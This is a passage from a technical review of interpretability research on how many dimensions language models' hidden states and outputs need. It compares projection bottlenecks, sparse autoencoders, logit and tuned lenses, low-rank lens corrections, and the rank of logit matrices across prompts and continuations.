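In Salfati's experiment, keeping a third of the dimensions, which held 99.9 percent of the variance, still tripled the perplexity. In Thomas's experiment, the same number of directions in the same model gave a perplexity ratio of 0.986 and 99 percent agreement. The two experiments differ in almost every choice described above. Thomas projected layer inputs on an easy text, apparently using directions computed from that text, while Salfati projected the states themselves on new text.

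The variance figures are less impressive than they look, because one direction dominates them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component holds about 97 percent of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer, because a few states are enormous. With only about 3 percent of the variance elsewhere, keeping 99 percent of the total can mean losing about a third of the variance outside that component. Delisle and Tan also found that the next 64 components left 54 percent of the remaining variance unexplained.

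Wang and colleagues found a median local effective rank of 29 at layer 6 of GPT-2. Salfati kept almost nine times as many directions and still failed to preserve the predictions, although that test narrowed more than one layer and used variance to choose the directions.

### Which directions to keep

Principal components minimise the squared reconstruction error, not the change in the predictions. In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 leading principal components with the 128 directions of block 15's output that best predicted the output of the last block. The two sets overlapped by 4 percent, barely more than the 3 percent or so expected for two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The predictive directions also explained the last block's output 23 percent better than the principal components. Salfati did not report perplexity for a model restricted to the predictive directions,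 so it is unclear how much narrower a bottleneck along them could be.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports something similar in instruction-tuned models. The direction that matters for the prediction was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, and the average angle was still 73 to 82 degrees at the final layer. But almost any two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a large angle alone is weak evidence that the directions that matter for prediction are separate from those with the most variance.

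Small differences between subspaces can have large effects. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* describes the reverse of a bottleneck experiment, removing a small set of directions and keeping the rest. Removing a learned component raised the next-token loss to 7.5 times its normal value, while removing the 24 leading principal components, which span nearly the same space, raised it to only 2.8 times.

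Training the directions on the output also seems to work better than choosing them afterwards. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained a 64-dimensional lens for GPT-2 Small, and its KL divergence was within 7 percent of the full-width lens's. Truncating the full-width lens to 64 dimensions after training raised the KL divergence by 54 percent. A lens has an easier task than a bottleneck, but in both cases the directions can be either trained on the output or chosen afterwards.

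Reconstruction error can still be useful. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compared nine ways of compressing a model's weights and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the error in each layer's activations and perplexity. For the error in the weights, the correlation was −0.43. Among similar methods on one model, a smaller activation error can therefore indicate lower perplexity. But the error's absolute size can be misleading, as it is for OPT and GPT-2.

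There is also little evidence that a large set of directions can be safely dropped. Salfati added a little noise to GPT-2's hidden states along each principal component in turn, with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the state vector's length. Averaged over tokens, the noise changed the next-token log-probability by about the same amount for all 768 components. Each low-variance component matters less in normal use because the states move less along it, but hundreds of them together may still matter.

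### Llama 3 8B and a text's own directions

An earlier experiment gave a much larger width. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) collected Llama 3 8B's layer outputs for each text, across all layers and tokens, in one matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. tailcalled then projected what each layer added to the residual stream onto the n leading directions of that matrix, and used a binary search to find the n at which the modified model gave the text the same probability as the original.

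Reproducing the next-token predictions for a short text about the meaning of life required 1,886 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. Three other texts, on relativity, a product launch and translation into French, required 3,329, 2,696 and 2,518 respectively.

For the first text, the probability was low and erratic up to about 300 directions, steadier but still low up to about 1,500, and back to normal between 1,500 and 2,000. In the middle range, the layers' outputs grew far larger than usual, apparently because the projection had removed something that normally limits their size. Because the probability did not rise smoothly with n, a binary search finds one crossing point, which isn't necessarily the smallest.

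Using only the 1,886 directions also changed the text the model generated, even though the total probability was unchanged. Its continuation of the same prompt stayed on topic but was ungrammatical: "to find happy. We is the meaning of life." Predictions can change while total probability stays the same, just as they can when the perplexity ratio is near 1. By the stricter standard of next-token agreement, 1,886 directions might be too few.

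tailcalled then measured how much the subspaces of different texts overlap. If two subspaces with a and b dimensions lie at random in d dimensions, their expected overlap is

a × b / d.

For widths of 1,886 and 2,518, this gives about 1,160 shared dimensions. The measured overlaps among the four texts matched the formula to within about 1 percent, as if each text used a random part of the space. tailcalled found this surprising, since all English text should share some grammar.

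A larger run used 1,291 texts that the model had generated without a prompt, most of them mathematics exercises. Stacking the directions from all the texts and taking another singular value decomposition gives the number of texts that used each direction, which equals its squared singular value. The counts ranged from about 625, roughly half the texts, to nearly all 1,291, so there was no sign of directions reserved for particular subjects.

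However, these counts are inconsistent with fully random subspaces. With 1,291 random subspaces, every direction's share of texts would lie within about three percentage points of the average. The actual shares ranged from 48 percent to almost 100 percent, so some directions must be used much more widely than others. Such a difference could easily be too small to notice when comparing only two texts at a time.

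The measured widths may also be too large. The matrix had one row per token and layer, so the text about relativity, with roughly 75 tokens and 32 layers, could fill at most about 2,400 dimensions, but its measured width was 3,329. This is probably because the code left the outputs of the feed-forward networks out of the matrix, a bug that tailcalled noticed at the time. If so, any directions beyond the first 2,400 or so are arbitrary, which would inflate the widths and could also make the subspaces look more random than they are. It isn't clear whether the run with 1,291 texts had the same bug.

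tailcalled calls the work a null result from a few days of experimenting and lists other choices that might have changed it. For example, one could order the directions by their effect on the probabilities instead of by singular value, or use KL divergence as the criterion. Using one set of directions for all 32 layers probably also raised the count, because different layers may write to different directions.

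The table compares the linear experiments.

| Source | Model | What the experimenter projected | Directions kept | Share of width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | GPT-J 6B | layer inputs | 128 | 3% | perplexity ratio 1.52, agreement 71.3% |
| Thomas | GPT-J 6B | layer inputs | 256 | 6% | perplexity ratio 0.992, agreement 98.6% |
| Thomas | GPT-2 | layer inputs | 256 | 33% | perplexity ratio 0.986, agreement 99.0% |
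| Salfati | GPT-2 | states at blocks 3 to 8 | 256 | 33% | perplexity ratio 3.1 |
| tailcalled | Llama 3 8B | layer outputs | 1,886 | 46% | original probability of one text |

None of these experiments also measured the local rank. Wang and colleagues estimated it at 5.6 for the middle of Llama 3 8B, so tailcalled's figure of 1,886 is more than 300 times as large. That ratio is only a rough indication because of the bug, the use of a single set of directions for all layers, and the requirement of no loss at all.

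### Sparse autoencoders as bottlenecks

The largest set of comparable results comes from sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan trained them on the middle layers of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text and allowing 64 active features per token. For nine of the models, they then replaced the hidden states at every position with the reconstructions and measured the increase in next-token loss on other Wikipedia text. The table shows results for five of these nine models. Its unexplained variance columns exclude the first principal component, which would otherwise hide most of the error.

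| Model | Unexplained by 64 fixed components | Unexplained by the best 64 components for each token | Unexplained by 64 sparse features | Added loss with sparse features | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% | 0.081 nats | 1.08 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% | 0.238 nats | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 59% | 25% | 0.089 nats | 1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 47% | 32% | 0.115 nats | 1.12 |
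| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 44% | 21% | 0.080 nats | 1.08 |

An increase of 8 to 27 percent in perplexity is small compared with the damage in Salfati's projections, but these reconstructions do not pass through a 64-dimensional bottleneck in the sense used above. For Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder chooses a different 64 of its 16,384 features for each token, so across many tokens the features can span the whole space. The choice alone can carry about 600 bits of information, in addition to the 64 activation values.

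The results are therefore compatible with the idea that each state needs few directions but different states need different ones. The comparison with principal components gives this some support. Choosing the best 64 components for each token reduced the unexplained variance in all five models, and a trained dictionary reduced it much further. But Delisle and Tan measured the loss only for the autoencoders, so the table does not show how much worse the predictions would be with 64 principal components.

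Using more active features reduces the error only gradually. In GPT-2, the unexplained variance outside the first component fell from 18 percent with 32 active features to 15 percent with 64 and 11 percent with 128.

The increase in loss depends on the model as well as the size of the error. The reconstruction missed more of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B than in Pythia 6.9B, but Qwen's loss rose only half as much. In GPT-2, missing 14 percent of the variance outside the first component raised the loss by 0.08 nats. Projecting onto Salfati's 256 components raised it by 1.1 nats, although they should have missed only about 3 percent of that variance if the 99.9 percent figure held on the test text. This may be partly because Salfati's projection affected several layers. A fixed projection also deletes the same directions from every state, so any information stored only in those directions is lost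 for every token, whereas an autoencoder's errors vary from token to token. The components were fitted to only 8,192 tokens, so they may also have captured much less of the variance in the test text.

Outliers take up capacity in these autoencoders. On tokens with enormous states, about 63 of the 64 active features went to rebuilding the first principal component in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B. Delisle and Tan therefore trained a second set of autoencoders on states without that component and added its exact value back afterwards. This one extra number cut the added loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 0.089 to 0.086 for Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone fitting a bottleneck to states with such outliers should probably store that component separately, or the fit may do badly on everything else. Explained variance, the usual score, is a poor guide to this problem, since the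 standard autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance.

Papers on sparse autoencoders often report the share of the loss that a reconstruction recovers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

(loss with zeroed states − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeroed states − original loss).

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction adds no loss, and 0 means that it is no better than setting every state to zero. Zeroing a layer usually ruins the predictions, so even a poor reconstruction can score well. For example, Pythia 6.9B normally has a loss of 2.97 nats. If zeroing its states raised that to 10 nats, the autoencoder that raised its perplexity by 27 percent would score 0.97.

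A nonlinear autoencoder without sparsity would more closely match the curved coordinates of the constant rank theorem. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) used one to compress residual-stream vectors to two numbers. The study evaluated the reconstructions by explained variance and used them to trace how states move through the layers, so its results don't show how well the model would predict text from them.

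*ResBM* (2026) describes a model with nonlinear bottlenecks built in from the start. They sit where the model is split between machines, to reduce the data sent between them. At each boundary, a small network compresses the layer's output, another expands it on the other side, and the residual stream keeps only its first k entries. Because the bottleneck is not trained to reconstruct the original state, the later layers can learn to use whatever it passes on. A width that works in this model might therefore be too narrow for the hidden states of a model trained without bottlenecks.

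## Reading the next token from a few trained dimensions

Lenses, which read a prediction from a middle layer without changing the model, have produced some very small dimension counts. Lombardo and colleagues, for example, write that 3 to 6 percent of the hidden dimensions are enough to match a full-rank lens. But the lens uses those dimensions only for a correction that it adds to the hidden state, and the full state still reaches the output.

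### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix W to a middle layer's hidden state, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(h) = W · norm(h).

This method needs no training. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, and the guesses gradually converged on the final prediction. For example, after "model with 175", an early guess was "million", while the final prediction was a comma.

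nostalgebraist's explanation for why this works at all is that each layer only adds to the state, and that training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The states therefore tend to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. But a model could rotate its hidden state at every layer and still compute the same predictions, and the logit lens would then return nonsense.

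Something similar happens in other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens's top guess in BLOOM and OPT 125M was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens. Its token probabilities, even when averaged over many positions, differed from the final layer's by a KL divergence of about 4 to 5 bits (roughly 3 nats) at most layers.

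Their tuned lens first passes the state through a trained affine map, with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = W · norm(Ah + b).

Training starts with A as the identity matrix, keeps the model and W fixed, and minimises the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. The lens therefore learns to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Its perplexity was much lower than the logit lens's in all the model families tested.

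### Low-rank corrections

For a model of width 4,096, A has about 17 million entries per layer. The low-rank versions save most of them by training only a correction to the identity:

low-rank lens(h) = W · norm(h + BCh + b).

C turns the state into r numbers, and B turns those back into d numbers. At r = 128, the two matrices together have about one million entries.

Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, trained lenses of nearly this form on OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 32 billion parameters. They set r to the width divided by 32, or about 3 percent of the width. Averaged over layers, the KL divergence of the low-rank lens differed from that of the full-rank lens by 0.12 to 0.15, depending on the model family. They chose 32 over 4, 16 and 64 as the best compromise between accuracy and size, so 3 percent is not a threshold.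 Their choice seems to be the source of the "3 to 6 percent" in Lombardo and colleagues' paper, which elsewhere gives the range as 3 to 10 percent.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* has more detailed results for GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768.

| Rank of the correction | Share of width | KL at the final layer | KL averaged over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.076 | 1.037 |
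| 8 | 1% | 0.055 | 0.799 |
| 32 | 4% | 0.048 | 0.696 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.043 | 0.600 |
| 128 | 17% | 0.040 | 0.574 |
| 384 | 50% | 0.036 | 0.539 |
| Full-rank lens | 100% | 0.041 | 0.543 |

The gap of at most 7 percent between rank 64 and full rank applies to the final layer. It is smaller than the variation between full-rank lenses trained from different random seeds, which ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. But the final layer is the easiest case, where even a rank-one correction gets down to 0.076. The lens there apparently reads the state just before the last block, because after that block the identity alone would reproduce the prediction exactly.

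For a bottleneck in the middle of the model, the average over all layers is more relevant. The full-rank lens is on average 0.54 nats away from the model. At rank 32, which is inside the 3 to 6 percent range, the average is 0.15 nats (28 percent) higher. Trimigno and colleagues' gaps are about the same size. It is debatable whether a gap of this size counts as "matching" the full-rank lens.

Truncating the full-rank correction to rank 64 after training, which keeps its strongest directions, raised the final-layer KL divergence by 54 percent. Projecting the correction onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised the divergence more than tenfold. The larger increase is unsurprising, because a random subspace of that size retains on average only a twelfth of the correction's squared size, while the best rank-64 approximation retains 59 percent.

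In GPT-2 Small, a different, low-rank correction does nearly as well as the full-rank one. The study's explanation is that the two corrections need to agree only on the states the model produces, and only where a difference would change the output.

Trimigno and colleagues, by contrast, describe full-rank corrections as intrinsically low-rank. For OLMo, they report an effective rank below 3 percent of the width but a participation ratio near half the width. With the definitions used here, the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, so they must have computed at least one of the two differently. This makes it hard to say how concentrated these corrections are.

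### What 3 to 6 percent refers to

The low-rank lens multiplies the d-dimensional state by I + BC, where I is the identity matrix and BC is a correction of rank r. If C maps a state to zero, that state reaches the output layer unchanged. These states form a space of at least d − r dimensions, so I + BC has rank at least d − r, and lowering r leaves more of the state unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, a lens with a rank-64 correction passes on at least 704 of the 768 dimensions.

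The rank of the correction to the logit lens does not measure how many dimensions the prediction depends on. After the last layer, the logit lens is exact, so the necessary correction has rank zero, but the prediction depends on nearly all the dimensions.

Lombardo and colleagues' justification for their method has this problem. They keep the k strongest directions of the correction, add the result to the full state, and argue that if the lens's prediction barely changes, projecting the state onto those k directions approximates the prediction well. This doesn't follow, because a small change would show that the rest of the correction is unnecessary, but the test leaves the rest of the state in place.

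A lens that reads only k dimensions would have to drop the identity term and compute W · norm(BCh + b). It could be much less accurate at the same rank, especially in late layers, where the logit lens already provides most of the accuracy without a correction. The low-rank results support only the narrower claim that a correction with a rank of 3 to 6 percent of the width recovers most of the improvement from a full-rank correction. This is useful for reducing the computation a lens needs, but it gives no upper limit on the number of dimensions the prediction depends on.

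### Three phases across depth

Lombardo and colleagues used trained corrections to ask where in the hidden state a lens finds its information, and how this location changes from layer to layer. They trained full-rank lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and then took three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each layer's correction, A minus the identity.
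2. Take the k input directions with the largest singular values. These span what the paper calls the predictive readout subspace.
3. Compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers by their principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The similarity score is the average cosine of these angles, so identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0.

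Two random subspaces score about 0.33 on average when k is 15 percent of the width and about 0.64 when it is 50 percent, so scores are comparable only at the same k. The paper tested values of k from 1 to 50 percent of the width and relied mainly on 5, 10 and 15 percent.

The similarity rose over the early layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and fell towards the end. Lombardo and colleagues therefore divide the layers into three phases.

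| Phase | Average share of layers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | The effective rank of the hidden states rises to its peak. The trained lens finds several candidate tokens, but the logit lens is right only about 1% of the time. |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | The effective rank is stable. The trained lens's top guess matches the final token more and more often, up to about 56% of the time. |
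| Focal Convergence | 21% | The layers' additions become up to ten times larger and concentrate on fewer directions. The logit lens reaches 30 to 50%. |

Deeper models mostly had a longer middle phase. Each additional layer lengthened it by 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo 2. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use their extra layers mainly to choose between candidates.

The rise and fall in similarity seems robust, since it appeared in both families and at every k. The division into exactly three phases is less certain. The procedure splits the curve at its midpoint and finds one bend in each half, so it always returns two boundaries. The lens's accuracy improved continuously, with no visible break at either boundary. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation rests on correlations, since they did not intervene in the models.

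It is also unclear how well the readout subspace captures the directions that carry predictive information. Directions are ranked by singular value, which measures how strongly the correction acts along a direction, not how much real states vary along it. If the correction multiplies one direction by 5 and the states vary along it by 0.01, the effect is 0.05. If it multiplies another direction by 0.5 and the states vary along it by 10, the effect is 5. The first direction ranks higher even though its effect is smaller. The 54 percent loss in GPT-2 Small came from choosing directions this way, with a subspace 8 percent as wide as the hidden state.

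Similarity could also fall near the output for a simpler reason. As the states approach the form that the unembedding takes as input, the lens's correction shrinks, and the leading directions of a small correction may be unstable. The similarity score does not depend on the correction's size, so it cannot distinguish this instability from a real change in the directions that carry predictive information.

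### What a lens finds after one layer

Lombardo and colleagues report that in the two 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens's top prediction after layer 1 matched the model's final prediction at about 20 percent of positions. In their results section, they give 28 to 33 percent for layer 1, apparently across all eight models, so the figure is uncertain. They infer that the predictive information is present from the earliest layers but that the logit lens fails to detect it.

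Many of these hits probably need very little information. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used tuned lenses in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to examine early guesses in four other models. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the vocabulary made up more than 75 percent of top guesses after the first layer, but only 33 percent of final predictions. By the final layer, the model had changed about 80 percent of these early guesses. The rest were correct largely because such tokens are common.

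Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens itself made the most frequent token dominate the early guesses. They trained another lens in which that token contributed to training a thousand times less often, and it still dominated. They also found that, on average, determiners first became the top guess at around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns and verbs did so at around layer 20.

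Much of the rest comes from the current token. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for small sets of weights that could reproduce bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. About 10 million weights were enough in models with up to a billion parameters, and most of these were in the first layer's feed-forward network. The first layer also rotated the hidden states sharply away from the current token's embedding and towards the final prediction.

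Even if the state were only the current token's embedding, a lens could supply the bigram statistics itself, because an affine map can give each token its own list of likely successors. A 20 percent hit rate after one layer is therefore compatible with a model that has barely used the context.

### Why a good reader is not a smaller model

A lens can be accurate at low rank because it leaves out the computation that later layers perform. Suppose a hidden state holds three numbers, g, x and y, each of which is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The later layers compute the gap between the logits of two tokens as

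gap = g + 2xy.

An affine lens cannot multiply x by y, and neither number alone gives any information about the product, so the best affine lens uses only g. When g is 1, this lens gives the first token a probability of 0.61, while the model gives it 0.95 or 0.27, depending on x and y. A lens restricted to one dimension therefore does exactly as well as one that can use all three, but the model needs all three, because deleting x and y would change every prediction.

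Comparing a low-rank lens with a full-rank lens cannot reveal directions that both miss. In the middle phase, even the full-rank lenses of Lombardo and colleagues disagreed with the model on at least 44 percent of tokens. Later layers also add information that the state does not yet contain. When nostalgebraist repeated a sentence containing the word "plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared among the leading guesses only in the last few layers. Attention probably did not copy it from the earlier position until then.

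Belrose and colleagues tested how closely a direction's effect on a tuned lens matches its effect on the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, which is good evidence that the lens relies on directions the model also uses. However, removing even the least influential direction changed the model's prediction by at least 0.002 bits. The hidden state has 1,024 dimensions, so the effects would total at least 2 bits if they simply added up. Directions that hardly affect a lens may therefore matter a great deal to the model when a bottleneck removes hundreds of them at once.

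A newly trained reader can also extract information that the model does not use. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), replacing the output layer of a very early Pythia 1B checkpoint with one from later in training lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats without changing the hidden states. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that simple probes could read nesting depth and distance from the hidden states of transformers trained on sequences of brackets, but removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect on performance.

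Because the lens is trained to match the final output, it may output an answer that the model has not yet computed. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* mentions this tendency to "skip ahead" past intermediate steps. In its experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, interventions tended to reduce toxicity least in the types of component where lenses detected the most, with a rank correlation of −0.43.

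The lens is also fitted only to the prediction at its own position. *MicroLens* (2026) describes questions about a city for which Gemma 3 4B needs the city's state or country. That information was readable at the city's token from as early as layer 7, and swapping it there redirected the answer in 92 to 98 percent of cases. The model did not use it at the position where it gives its answer. A compression that kept only what a lens needs at the answer position could therefore remove what the model needs at the city's token.

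Low-rank lenses can replace the last part of the computation for easy tokens. Trimigno and colleagues stopped three models at a middle layer whenever the lens's prediction was confident enough. About half the tokens stopped early, and more than 90 percent of those predictions matched the full model's. But the layers before the stopping point ran at full width, and the other half of the tokens went through every layer.

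*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* comes closest to testing both the reader's directions and the rest of the state. It describes a "prediction interface" of fewer than 20 effective dimensions across 18 models, on prompts with one-token answers. The interface includes the predicted token's unembedding direction and two sets of directions along which the states vary most between prompts. Disturbing the higher-variance set changed the output immediately, while disturbing the other set changed it several tokens later. The thousands of remaining directions contributed only weakly to the next-token readout, but generation depended on them at every step.

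The size of the interface is less informative than it looks because the method limits each of the two sets to 12 directions. Adding the unembedding direction brings the maximum to 25, regardless of the model's width.

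## The rank of a model's outputs over many prompts and continuations

One can also count dimensions without looking inside the model. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) uses only the probabilities a model returns for a given text. The researchers found that a low-rank matrix approximates these probabilities fairly well, even when the matrix covers predictions many words after the prompt. But the error falls so slowly as the rank grows that the result does not identify a particular number of dimensions.

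### Prompts as rows, continuations as columns

The extended logit matrix has one row for each prompt, which Golowich and colleagues call a history, and one block of columns for each text that might follow, called a future. To fill in one block of a row, they run the model on the history followed by the future and record the logits for the next token, minus their average. If the futures include every possible text up to some length, a row is enough to compute the probability of any continuation of its prompt up to that length, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of the continuation's tokens.

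In a made-up language with only two tokens, "yes" and "no", the two centred logits are always opposite numbers, so we only need to list the one for "yes".

| Prompt | Nothing added | "yes" added | "no" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A logit of 0 gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, a logit of 1 gives 0.88, and a logit of 2 gives 0.98. All three prompts give the same next-token prediction, but the predictions after that differ. The table has rank two because row C is the average of rows A and B.

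The softmax bottleneck does not force such a table to have low rank. With two tokens, the centred next-token logits are always multiples of (1, −1), so they have rank one. Each entry in the table is such a multiple, but the output layer does not constrain how the multiples relate to one another. If the last entry of row C were 0, the rank would be three. Golowich and colleagues make the same argument for longer texts, where the number of free multiples, and so the possible rank, grows exponentially with length. A model's width limits the rank of each block of columns, but not the rank of many blocks side by side. Chance would not produce low rank either, since the singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers are all of similar size.

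### How the error falls with rank

Golowich and colleagues tested five trained models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-1B, Gemma-1B and Mamba-1.4B, which is not a transformer. For the main experiments, they cut about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, each at most 200 characters long, from Wikipedia articles. The full vocabulary would have given the matrix about ten trillion entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability when the future was its only input. This left about five billion entries.

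They then approximated the matrix at different ranks, turned the approximate logits back into probabilities and measured the average KL divergence from the model's own probabilities. For OLMo-7B, the divergence fell roughly as a power law between rank 5 and rank 500, reaching about 0.1 nats. The curve looked similar for matrices with 2, 4, 8 and 16 times fewer entries, so they expect it to hold for matrices far too large to compute.

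The singular values also followed a power law, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α ranged from 0.536 for OLMo-7B to 0.573 for Llama-1B, but was 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1B. The squared singular values fall as i^(−2α), so their sum stays finite only if α is above ½. In that case, some fixed rank achieves any chosen relative error, however large the matrix becomes. If α is below ½, the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix. The models therefore acquire low rank in this sense during training. In OLMo-1B, the error of the low-rank approximations dropped sharply early in training and then slowly rose, so the final model was somewhat less compressible than an early one.

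But the fixed rank can be very large. For an infinitely large matrix with OLMo-7B's exponent, the share of the matrix's squared size that a rank-r approximation misses falls as r^(−0.072). A rank-500 approximation would still miss about 61 percent, and halving the remaining error would require multiplying the rank by about 15,000, or by about 115 with Llama-1B's exponent. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, and a fall of 0.04 would put OLMo-7B below the threshold. These figures are for squared error in the logits, and the KL divergence may fall faster.

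*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, found a similarly slow decline in OLMo 2 1B. It measured the average absolute error of low-rank approximations to the model's logits, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures mostly generated by the model. The error fell roughly as r^(−0.1), where r is the rank, so raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes only 37 percent of the error, and halving it takes about a thousand times the rank. The paper proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn any model of approximately low logit rank by querying it, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster than this.

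A power law has no bend to mark where the rank should be cut off. Multiplying the rank by ten reduces the error by the same proportion wherever one starts, so the choice of rank depends entirely on the error one will accept. The soft counts don't solve this problem. For an exact power law with OLMo-7B's exponent, their values are as follows.

| Rows in the matrix | Participation ratio | Effective rank, squared values | Effective rank, unsquared values |
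|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28 | about 210 | about 1,800 |
| 10,000 | 35 | about 410 | about 7,100 |

The model is the same in both rows, and only the number of sampled texts differs.

Two features of the experiment probably make the matrix look simpler than the model's behaviour on real text. First, histories and futures come from different articles, so the model's next prediction will depend mostly on the future. If it depended on nothing else, all rows would be identical and the matrix would have rank one. The low-rank approximations do improve on a baseline that ignores the history, but there may be less left to explain than in a coherent text. Second, the matrix includes only the 50 most likely tokens after each future alone, which can leave out a name that is likely only because it appears in the history. Repeating the analysis for OLMo-1B with 200 tokens and with 50 random ones gave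 exponents of 0.543 and 0.527 respectively, but random tokens would rarely include such names.

### Continuing a prompt through unrelated prompts

If a prompt's row is a combination of other rows, the prompt can be continued without showing it to the model. In the made-up language, the row for prompt C is half the row for A plus half the row for B. Running the model on A and B and averaging the two logits for "yes" gives 1, the correct value for C. If the sampled token is "yes", adding it to both A and B and running the model again gives logits of 2 and 0. Their average is 1, which is again correct for C.

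The combination also has to fit the later columns. Prompt A alone matches C perfectly on the next token, but after "yes" its probability is 0.98, while C's is 0.88.

Golowich and colleagues call this procedure LinGen and tested it on OLMo-1B with 50 prompts from Wikipedia. For each prompt, they used regression to find the combination of 40,000 other histories that best reproduced its row over 10,000 futures. They then generated five continuations of 15 tokens and added up the KL divergence from the real model over the 15 positions. In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens among all the histories and did the same among the futures, which turned both into nonsense.

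| Method | Total KL, ordinary histories | Total KL, nonsense histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen fitted to the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1B with only the last 5 tokens visible | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| OLMo-1B before its final training stage | 6.46 | 6.55 |

LinGen matched the finished model more closely than the model's own checkpoint after four trillion training tokens did. The version fitted only to the next token did well on the first token and much worse afterwards, so the relations among prompts extend beyond the next token. Even with nonsense histories, the continuations contained information about the prompt. One continuation of a text about a radio station in Oklahoma mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa. None of the nonsense histories was about that station, so the information must have come from the coefficients.

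The result is weaker evidence of low dimension than it may seem, because LinGen uses up to 40,000 coefficients per prompt, far more than the model's width, and Golowich and colleagues did not limit the combination to a low rank. Even so, LinGen's error averages 0.19 nats per token with ordinary histories. Finding the coefficients also requires the model's outputs on the target prompt followed by each of the 10,000 futures. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different model could supply the coefficients but did not test this.

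### Next tokens counted in the training text

Izzo's low-rank fit came closer to the next-token frequencies than any trained Pythia model did, but it covers only the columns with no continuation added. It also had a large advantage over a transformer, because each of the 84,000 contexts got its own 2,560 adjustable numbers. A transformer must compute its final state from the text, using one set of weights for all contexts.

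Many of the targets were also easy. Half of the contexts had an entropy below 0.24 nats, so one continuation was nearly certain. Other targets were unreliable because their contexts were rare. Among the tenth of contexts where Pythia 12B was furthest from the frequencies, the median context occurred only twice in the training text. The one or two tokens that happened to follow such a context are mostly noise, and part of the fit's advantage probably comes from memorising them.

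Sampling noise does not explain all of the gap. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the distance between Pythia 12B's predictions and the frequencies had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the entropy of the frequencies. The model therefore did worst where many continuations were plausible, even though the frequencies there are fairly reliable.

Izzo notes that the sample may be larger than it looks, because the 84,000 contexts occur about 254 billion times in the training text, which is not far below the number of predictions a Pythia model makes in training. This only partly resolves the concern about sample size, because rank depends on the number of different contexts, and repeating a context adds no new row to the matrix.

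### A nonlinear count of output dimensions

Rank can overstate the dimension of a curved set of outputs. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measured the outputs in a way that allows for curvature. They ran a model over a long text, recorded the vector of log-probabilities at every position and counted the share S(ε) of all pairs of vectors that lie within a distance ε of each other. The correlation dimension is the exponent D in

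S(ε) ∝ ε^D, for small ε.

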